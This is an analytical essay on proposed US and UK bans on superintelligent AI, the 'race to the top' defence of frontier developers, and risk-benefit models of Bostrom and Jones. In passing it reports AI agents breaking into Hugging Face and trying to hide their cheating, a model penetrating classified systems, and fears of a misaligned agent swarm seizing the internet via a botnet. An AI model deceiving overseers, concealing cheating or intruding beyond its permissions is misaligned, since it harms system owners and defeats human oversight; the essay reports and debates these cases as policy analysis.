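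Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government replied that it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Ministers were exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gives November 13 as the date of the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, and says the bill is unlikely to get much further.

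### Whether today's models already fall under the ban

Supporters say they want to ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone, which requires a legal definition that separates the two. The summary of September 3 set a very low threshold. It covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The best models of late 2026 write software, prove theorems, translate and analyse documents at least as well as most people, which on an ordinary reading is already a broad range of tasks.

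The summary lowered the threshold from superintelligence to artificial general intelligence, which Roll Call describes as AI that could equal human reasoning, by including systems that merely "match" people. A law with that wording might therefore have banned models already on sale.

The sponsors' September 23 release, which the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprinted, has a narrower definition. The system must now exceed human performance across "most domains". This is better, but it still doesn't specify which humans. A late-2026 model may well beat an average adult in most intellectual fields while falling short of the best specialist in many. A 20-year sentence should not depend on which of the two the jury has in mind, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids.

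The other half of the definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is much closer to what people fear. No existing model is known to have that ability. But nobody can safely test for it, and a developer would have to predict it before training the system. Regulators would therefore have to rely on things they can measure, such as the number of training operations, which a company knows in advance. That number is a poor guide to danger because better methods let developers get more ability out of the same amount of computing.

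Another option is to ban systems that show certain warning signs, but existing models already show some of them. According to Roll Call, the American bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating. If that counts as deception, the ban would cover models that OpenAI had already built by July. Stan describes one of the listed characteristics, a system's ability to change its own functions, only as a warning sign to watch for. Treating it that way would give officials more discretion but make it less clear to the public what is illegal.

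The British definition avoids the comparison with humans but may also be too broad. In his essay for Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A model that could do the same in Britain could arguably "circumvent" the intelligence services and seriously damage national security. The definition does not require the model to act without human direction, so a tool operated by a spy might qualify. A court would have to apply the law as written, even though ControlAI clearly has something far more powerful in mind.

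An earlier American bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (AGORA, 2025), suggests a possible fix. It counts a system as superintelligent only if it has every characteristic on a list, including matching or exceeding people across most domains and enabling software to pursue broad objectives by itself for long stretches in open-ended environments. This definition would exclude a clever program that only answers questions, but it might include agents that work alone for days.

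Supporters could reply that a threshold can be useful without being exact, just as a speed limit is useful even though it forbids some harmless driving. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, so it seems sensible to leave a margin. This is a fair defence of a low threshold, but a wider margin also means banning more useful AI.

### The benefits that a ban would cost

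Casar expects AI to bring medical breakthroughs and says the bill would not pause all AI systems. Sobel told Parliament that AI has vast potential benefits for science and medicine. Both answer the objection about lost benefits by saying that people can get most of them from systems that remain under human control.

This is only a partial reply, because a model that gets better at designing medicines, for example, may also get better at designing poisons. ControlAI's draft would require developers to manage even harmless capabilities if these are likely to improve a precursor skill, which could affect a great deal of medical research. The draft limits this effect by requiring that the burden on a developer be proportionate to the risk, and that precautions restrict no more than the identified threats require. Much would depend on how ministers wrote the detailed rules. Some benefits might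 also need superintelligence itself, and how much those are worth is a separate dispute.

Even people who share the fear can find a ban too sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

### Builders in other countries

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about companies also applies to countries. If OpenAI's withdrawal would achieve nothing because Google would carry on, an American ban might achieve nothing because China would. The British ban would be even easier to escape, because ControlAI's draft exempts activities that take place wholly outside the United Kingdom, so a company could train its models abroad. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international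 agreement.

Both bills therefore treat a national ban as a first step. The American bill would make it US policy to seek agreements and use export controls against superintelligence anywhere. ControlAI's draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year about it. Miotti thinks a worldwide prohibition is enforceable because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and because large data centres are visible to satellites. But Miotti warns that it may stop being enforceable within a few years, as developers learn to do more with less hardware. Whether inspectors could verify a worldwide ban is a separate technical question.

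Supporters also argue that no country would gain by cheating, because a superintelligence would threaten its builder as much as anyone else. But a leader who thinks his own side could control the system won't be persuaded and has a strong reason to race for it, and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A treaty would therefore require the main powers to agree about the danger as well as to trust each other's inspectors.

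Sanders points to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Miotti points to the absence of any nuclear detonation in conflict since 1945. These precedents show that bitter rivals can make agreements about a weapon they both fear. But the nuclear powers kept thousands of warheads throughout, and several more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Governments could tolerate this because a warhead does nothing until somebody launches it. If Miotti is right that a superintelligence would act on its own, a single failure of the ban could be fatal.

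## The view that a careful company may proceed because others will

If a ban will not hold and somebody will build superintelligence anyway, it matters who does. Developers who take the danger seriously use this argument to justify their own work, saying that the world is safer with a careful company at the front of the field than if that company stayed out.

### The developers' case

OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei (2026) gives a fuller version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the chance of an AI disaster depends on what developers do. Whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside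 it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Since several companies can build powerful AI, he thinks one that does these things well can lower the risk from all of them, provided the others copy it.

Amodei calls this copying a "Race to the Top". Rivals can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses and advocacy can improve the rules governments write. Amodei also asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

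That is one executive's recollection, but a later event fits it. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman then announced that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. A rival copied the practice, though we can't tell from this how much safer it made anyone.

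### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

The promise about evaluators was the first step of a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Two developments had convinced Amodei that careful building was no longer enough. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as that one, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars, far above the thresholds in most laws but far short of extinction.

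In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. American competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so the companies might need government waivers (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Amodei thinks regulation would work best because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate (quoted in The American Conservative, *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*). Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November he added an outline for legislation.

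Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. The models of that period could barely act or deceive, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about research, but he also wants the time for public deliberation, and legislators could have used three more years to deliberate, whatever the models were like.

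He still opposes a general pause, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. If Anthropic no longer believed that, he says, it would stop. That belief is compatible with Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence yet, but it is a weak reason to keep moving toward the point where the company would need one.

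Amodei's fear of authoritarian states also limits how much he would slow down. He told CNN that if progress is too slow, "the wrong people will be in charge" (NDTV, *Can AI Kill Humans?*). Anthropic hopes that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 and so avoid a close race with China. But the United States may already have room to slow down. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal.

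Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September proposal. Trump rejected it, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, Alberto reports. The companies therefore had a plan for slowing down together but no government willing to organise it, and they kept developing AI.

### When joining the race lowers the risk

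To illustrate the developers' claim with invented figures, suppose the total chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if a careful company abstains. If it joins, and its only effect is to improve safety work across the field, the chance falls to 18%. Everyone alive is then a little safer, as Amodei says.

Suppose joining also speeds up the race. Rivals raise more money, release models sooner and spend less time on tests, which adds four percentage points to the risk and brings the total to 22%. The company has then made everyone less safe by joining, even though its safety work is as good as before.

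Joining adds risk through acceleration and removes risk through better safety. If better safety removes two points of risk, joining is good for the world if acceleration adds less than that and bad if it adds more. Showing that a company is more careful than its rivals therefore doesn't show that joining is good for the world, because acceleration may add more risk than the company's care removes.

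The result of this calculation also depends on when the company makes it. A founder deciding whether to start a company can still avoid all the acceleration it would cause. Several years later, most of that acceleration has happened, and closing the company would not undo it. Its staff and computers might go to less careful rivals. So it could have been wrong to found Anthropic and still be right to keep it open, although the company must decide again how fast to move with each new model.

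### How much one company speeds up the others

The evidence on whether Anthropic has accelerated the field is indirect, because nobody can observe how the past six years would have gone without it. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he sees a tension because a leading company also has more power to raise other companies' standards.

One reason to think the effect is small is that the leaders are close together. American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If the leader vanished and its nearest rival was three months behind, the rival would presumably reach the same point only three months later.

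That reasoning assumes that the rival would have been just as fast without a leader to follow, which is doubtful. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride in another rider's slipstream. The developers train on the outputs of American models, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow. This estimate is for all American companies together, and a single company's effect must be smaller, since its rivals could follow another company. But it shows that a narrow gap is poor evidence that leaders have little effect on those behind them.

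A company can also accelerate AI development by prompting others to start competitors. Häggström recounts that DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but did not trust DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and Musk's xAI, resulting in four competitors instead of one. Each group could take the existing companies as given and conclude that a better one would help, without having to consider the competitors that distrust of its own company would later produce.

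Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low for superintelligence. He also notes a concession in Amodei's essay that a company in second place can still push others to improve their safety, though less strongly. If so, a company could keep much of the safety gain while speeding up the race less. That seems a better policy than leading, unless the extra influence of first place is very large.

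All this shows that the acceleration is real, but not whether it is larger than the safety gain. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei's concern is sincere but argues that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race. The American Conservative similarly complains that rules only large companies can afford would create a cartel. A proposal can benefit its author and still be right. But a calculation that a two-point error can reverse falls far short of Saunders's standard of overwhelming evidence.

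### Why distrust makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of such a race. Each team can gain speed by taking fewer precautions. The first to finish builds the AI, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was. In the model, extra teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between them. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities.

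A simpler example with two companies and invented numbers shows the effect of enmity. Each company can run a long safety test or skip it. If both run the test, they have equal chances of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If only one skips it, that company is sure to win and the risk is 15%. If both skip it, their chances are equal again and the risk is 20%. Each company values its own victory at 100, its rival's at 50 and a catastrophe at 0.

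If the rival runs the test, a company that also runs it can expect 0.9 × 75 = 67.5, since 75 is the average value of the two possible victories. Skipping gives it 0.85 × 100 = 85. If the rival skips the test, running it gives 0.85 × 50 = 42.5, and skipping gives 0.8 × 75 = 60. So each company does better by skipping, whatever the other does. Both skip and get 60, although each could expect 67.5 if both ran the test. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

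The dilemma disappears if the risks stay the same but each company instead values its rival's victory at 95, and so does not think it a disaster to lose. Each company then does better by running the test, whatever its rival does. It gets 87.75 rather than 85 if the rival runs the test, and 80.75 rather than 78 if the rival does not.

In the example, the more a careful company believes that only it can be trusted, the more reason it has to cut corners to win. Coxon described that state of mind at Anthropic. The example also supports Amodei's wish for coordinated slowing, because a binding rule that makes both companies run the test leaves both better off. A company that runs the test alone lowers the risk only from 20% to 15%, and its rival wins.

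### The unilateralist's curse

Even without a race, somebody may take a step that most developers think too dangerous. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for all of them. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or reckless, because honest people make errors in both directions, and the person who acts is likely to be the one who has most underestimated the danger.

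Suppose five companies are each considering an unsafe step, such as letting a model design its successor without supervision. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. Over three such steps, that chance rises to about 79%, even though each company judges correctly nine times out of ten.

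Real companies probably do not err independently, because they build similar systems, use similar tests and hire from one another. A model that wrongly passes one company's tests may therefore pass them all. Suppose there is a 5% chance that all five companies make the same mistake, and that separate mistakes bring each company's total chance of error to 10%. The table below compares this case with the two extremes. Its last column shows how often the group would go wrong if at least three companies had to agree to the step.

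| How the companies' errors are related | At least one company wrongly judges the step safe | At least three do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Partly shared | 27.5% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also make a vote less useful. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. This works very well if the companies' errors are independent and not at all if they are identical. Commercial pressure may also make each company more likely to err, whether or not their errors are correlated. If every company wants the step to be safe, each one's chance of error may be well above 10%.

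The curse implies that even a careful company can raise the risk by joining. If four companies each have a 10% chance of wrongly proceeding, the chance that at least one does so is 34%. Adding a fifth company with only a 2% chance raises the total to 36%, because its own care does not prevent the others' mistakes. But if its research and example also cut the others' error rates from 10% to 8%, the total falls to 30%. A careful company therefore has to justify joining by its effect on the others, and Amodei claims that his Race to the Top provides such an effect.

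The reverse problem arises when everyone has a veto. If all five companies must agree to a safe step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. The curse is therefore a reason to share decisions, but not by itself a reason to defer to the most cautious party.

### Whether "someone else would have done it" is an excuse

If the careful company's presence makes no difference to the total risk, it might say that it has done nothing wrong, because the same danger would have existed without it. Derek Parfit argues against this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can say that the man would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that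 together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. So if several companies together endanger everyone, none of them is excused because the others would have created the same danger without it.

The excuse is better when taking part keeps out somebody worse. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. A person who looks only at consequences would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this advice ignores that George himself would be doing what he believes is wrong, and that people are responsible for their own projects in a way that they are not responsible for everyone else's.

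Some AI researchers are in George's position. The Associated Press reports that Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, says people he knows feel trapped. They fear that if their companies stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. The comparison with George is quite close for an individual researcher, because a company that loses one engineer will usually hire another.

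George's excuse fits the founding of a company much less well. Williams's story has only one job, so George would keep the zealous chemist out by taking it. OpenAI carried on after Anthropic was founded, so the race gained a company. A founder who uses George's excuse has to show that the new company draws customers, money or talent away from worse ones and doesn't mainly enlarge the field.

Joining a race is also different from failing to stop one. If several drivers are racing through a town, someone who joins because the others will race anyway is himself endangering people on the pavement, while a resident who stays at home is not, even if she could have done more to prevent the race. Häggström makes a similar point about AI companies. He accepts that their belief that others will build the technology helps to explain their behaviour, but says that an explanation is not automatically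 an excuse. He compares acting on that belief and on commercial incentives to always choosing the selfish option in a prisoner's dilemma.

A defender of Anthropic could answer that the company is more like a driver who joins the race to get in front and slow the others down. If this works, every resident is safer, and it would be odd for them to complain that he drove. That seems right, and it is why a reduction from 20% to 18% would be a serious justification. But he has to actually slow the race. His intention doesn't help the residents if he keeps pace with the leaders and the others speed up to pass him. He should also support the police if they try to close the road.

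Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for binding rules on the whole industry. He told CBS that everyone should have a say and that he does not want people to feel that a few companies are doing as they please, according to 龙 in *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*. But in the same interview he rejected the Sanders ban because the world would never get the medical breakthroughs he expects from AI. If his rivals' behaviour were his only justification for going ahead, he would have no reason to oppose a ban that also stopped them. His case therefore also depends on the benefits being worth some risk.

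## The view that the benefits can justify the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, and the strongest case for accepting some chance of extinction starts from those deaths. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that everyone now alive will die even if nobody builds superintelligence, most of them within a few decades. This is his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that everyone will die if anyone builds it. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, since a patient accepts some chance of dying on the operating table because the disease will otherwise kill him. Bostrom, a philosopher, is well aware of the danger and did much to make people take extinction from AI seriously.

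A well-aligned superintelligence might also remove other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. If these threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year (an invented figure), the chance over a century would be about 9.5%. Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival might then accept a single 5% risk to remove them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

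### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much risk greater wealth could justify. He supposes that each year of using an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, but also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure.

To weigh the risk against the growth, he values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance each year of losing everything is then as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption. The growth is worth 10%, so they should go ahead. If the risk is 2% a year, it is as bad as losing 12%, more than the growth is worth, so they should stop at once.

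As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption. With the 1% risk, they should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called gamma. If gamma is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People should then use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times as rich, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If gamma is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have run a 2% risk.

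In a second version of the model, people take the whole risk once, when they switch the AI on. The table gives the largest risk they should accept.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

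Infinite consumption justifies so little risk in the lower rows because well-being has a ceiling when gamma is above 1. With gamma at 2, an average American's well-being is now 6 on Jones's scale and could never pass 7. Going straight from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14%. But with Jones's discounting of the future, ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to 7.1%.

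Longer lives raise the acceptable risk again because the ceiling limits how good each year can be, not how many years people live. If AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 to 200 years, and with gamma at 2 the acceptable risk from fast growth rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Unless gamma is close to 1, the case for accepting a large risk depends almost entirely on AI's medical benefits. Jones doubts that gamma is that low, because at 1 or below people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. His model gives little support to a developer who defends a 10% risk by pointing to economic growth, but a good deal more to one who expects AI to double the human lifespan.

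### The break-even risk for a longer life

Bostrom begins by counting only years of life. Suppose that people can expect L more years without superintelligence and M more years with it, and that launching it has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. People who launch it can then expect (1 − p) × M years on average. This is more than L if

p < 1 − L/M.

Bostrom sets L, the average number of years people have left to live, at 40, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For M, the average number of years they would have left with new medicine, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives roughly 1,400 years. The break-even risk, at which expected years of life are the same whether or not the risk is taken, is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

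The figure of 1,400 years is a guess about treatments that nobody has invented, but disputing it doesn't help a critic much. If the figure were only 200 years, the break-even risk would still be 80%, and if superintelligence added just 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%. A better objection is that a gamble can raise people's average lifespan and still be a bad gamble. Bostrom accepts this. In the discussion below the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied to a critic that the calculation was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, although his own table lists that figure under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk".

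### Risk aversion

The formula implies that a coin flip between doubling one's remaining years and dying immediately is a fair bet. Bostrom concedes that few people would take it, so he adds a curve on which later years are worth less than earlier ones. Someone with preferences of this type will accept the same maximum risk for every doubling of their remaining years, and 1,400 years is 40 years doubled slightly more than five times. The largest risk a person should take for 1,400 years instead of 40 can therefore be calculated from the largest they would take for 80.

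| Largest risk of immediate death for 80 years instead of 40 | Largest risk for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 1% | 5% |

The 40% row matches the curve that Bostrom takes from health economics. A 40% limit seems high, since few healthy 40-year-olds would accept a 40% chance of dying tonight to live to 120 instead of 80. For people whose limit is 1%, the risk that Hubinger and Hinton describe is too large even if the reward is 1,400 years of life.

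The break-even risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3%, Bostrom's formulas put it at 44% instead of 97%, or at 72% if life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now. The break-even risk therefore ranges from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people differ, and that range is too wide to settle whether a 10% risk is worth taking.

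### The option of waiting

The break-even calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, but people could also delay the launch to make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk each year while people go on dying of other causes. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once when the risk starts at 5%, to wait about 8 months when it starts at 20%, and to wait 9.4 years when it starts at 50%.

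These delays are short partly because the model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year. For the average remaining life to be 40 years, that chance has to be 2.5%. But the 170,000 people who actually die each day add up to only about 0.8% of humanity a year, because most people die old.

If a one-year delay lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, then with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, a person's chance of living through the year and then surviving the launch is 0.975 × 0.82, or about 80%, the same as with an immediate launch. With the real death rate of 0.8%, the chance is 0.992 × 0.82, or 81.3%, so waiting is better. Putting 0.8% into his formula lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, far fewer people would die waiting for a given gain in safety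 than the paper suggests, provided that researchers make progress in the meantime.

Waiting would do even less harm if weaker AI systems produced good treatments for ageing, as supporters of a ban hope. Bostrom agrees that postponing superintelligence for 50 years might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years.

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once a superintelligent system exists and researchers can study it, so he advises developers to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying the system. This assumes that the main danger comes with deployment, although the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. The pause also requires a developer that is far enough ahead of its rivals to wait. Bostrom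 likes the idea of a leading company using up its lead this way, but he notes that leads now last only a few months.

He thinks a badly designed pause could make things worse by pushing the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or by becoming a permanent ban. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and he doesn't estimate how likely each outcome is.

### Who would gain and who would lose

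A delay would affect some people very differently from the average. For a patient who has a 50% chance of dying within the year, an immediate launch would give an 80% chance of a much longer life. The same one-year delay would cut her chance roughly in half, to 41% (0.5 × 0.82). A healthy 20-year-old is almost certain to live through the year, so waiting would raise his chance from 80% to nearly 82%.

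Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the objection that the old have already had their share of life, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. His point is fair, but it doesn't settle how much risk the young should bear for the old.

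Jones's model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk. With gamma at 2, the average American values a year of life at six times their yearly consumption, but someone who consumes half as much values it at only two and a half times theirs. The poorer person should therefore accept a 2% yearly risk of extinction in exchange for 10% growth, while the average American should refuse.

Both arguments assume that the benefits reach the people in question. For anyone who never gets the new medicine, M equals L, so the break-even risk is zero. If one person in ten got 1,400 years and the rest got nothing extra, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the break-even risk based on that average would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking their lives entirely for other people's benefit. Bostrom does not address most questions about how the gains would be shared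 in his paper.

### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent all future people from existing. Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. He says he doesn't endorse this as the whole truth about ethics.

Bostrom's earlier work instead supports delay. Häggström relates that Bostrom once estimated, on conservative assumptions, that 10^16 more people could live on Earth in the future, over a million times the present population. If each of them counts as much as someone alive now, almost any delay that makes extinction less likely is worthwhile. About 62 million people die each year. Even if a year's delay made each of them miss 1,400 years of life, it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by one in eight million, assuming that future people live about as long as people do today.

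The other threats to humanity limit how long it makes sense to wait. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes and a 5% risk from AI, research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year. People who cared only about humanity's survival should wait around 16 years, until the AI risk is down to about 1%.

It is hard to know whether possible people should count this much. One reader of Bostrom's paper objected that if they count for nothing, earlier generations could have justified risking extinction for a tiny chance of immortality, and no one now alive might ever have been born. Another replied that there are so many possible people that counting them makes the interests of the eight billion existing people negligible. Both objections seem strong, which is a reason to give future people some weight, but not so much that their interests override all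 others.

Giving even a modest weight to later generations changes the best delay. A third reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. In the case where the best delay had been 8 months, it became 11 years, even with Bostrom's high death rate. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

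People who exist now also have wishes about what happens after their deaths. Bostrom considers an old woman who wants a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but he thinks that young people's concern for their parents roughly cancels this out. This argument covers only relatives who are already alive. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that he also cares about future generations and that the analysis does not account for this.

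One of Jones's results seems to favour speed, but it again compares using AI now with never using it. With gamma at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many generations would enjoy the longer lives. But future generations could have the same long lives, and a better chance of existing, if people adopted AI later at a lower risk. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

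### Whether a company may take the gamble for everyone

Even if the gamble is worth taking after allowing for risk aversion, waiting and future people, that doesn't give any company the right to take it. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if he is right that the operation would add ten years to her life. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent, and thinks the gamble should require at least the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that one can study the consequences of a choice independently of who ought to make it. He is right, but this means his paper can't show that a company is entitled to take the gamble.

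Surgeons operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and will die without treatment. A defender of the companies could argue that humanity is in much the same position because asking eight billion people is so difficult. The comparison fails because people are conscious, and many have already said that they object. There is also no emergency for humanity as a whole if a few years of delay would lower the risk and cause few additional deaths. People who are dying now do face an emergency and have the strongest claim to be heard, but a company cannot assume that it speaks for them.

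The people who run the companies may also be poor judges of what risk everyone else should accept. Binder finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger gambles than would be rational for humanity, since they stand to gain a longer life and don't count the future generations who would never exist if the gamble failed. Like the companies' financial stake in going ahead, this is a reason for somebody else, most obviously governments, to check the calculation and make the decision, even if the companies have the odds right.

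## The view that a government veto would be the greater danger

Letting governments decide carries its own risks. Some critics of a government veto think the catastrophe is too speculative to justify one. Others expect that rules would protect the largest companies or help China, and still others fear what a state would do with the power to halt or direct AI.

### Whether the forecasts justify stopping anyone

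In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Narayanan (2026) explains the comparison in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* Factory owners first tried swapping their steam engines for electric generators, but this did not work. They needed 40 years to rebuild factories around the assembly line and change how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan thinks AI will require a similar reorganisation, which would give people decades to find faults and keep control.

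Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. A 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war within a decade is different, because no measurement today can show what leaders will do in a future crisis.

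Like LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor distrust percentage estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, because forecasters have no record of past cases, as car insurers do, and cannot calculate exact odds, as poker players can. They also invoke the principle of liberal government that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to develop AI restricts freedom in this way, while spending public money on defences does not.

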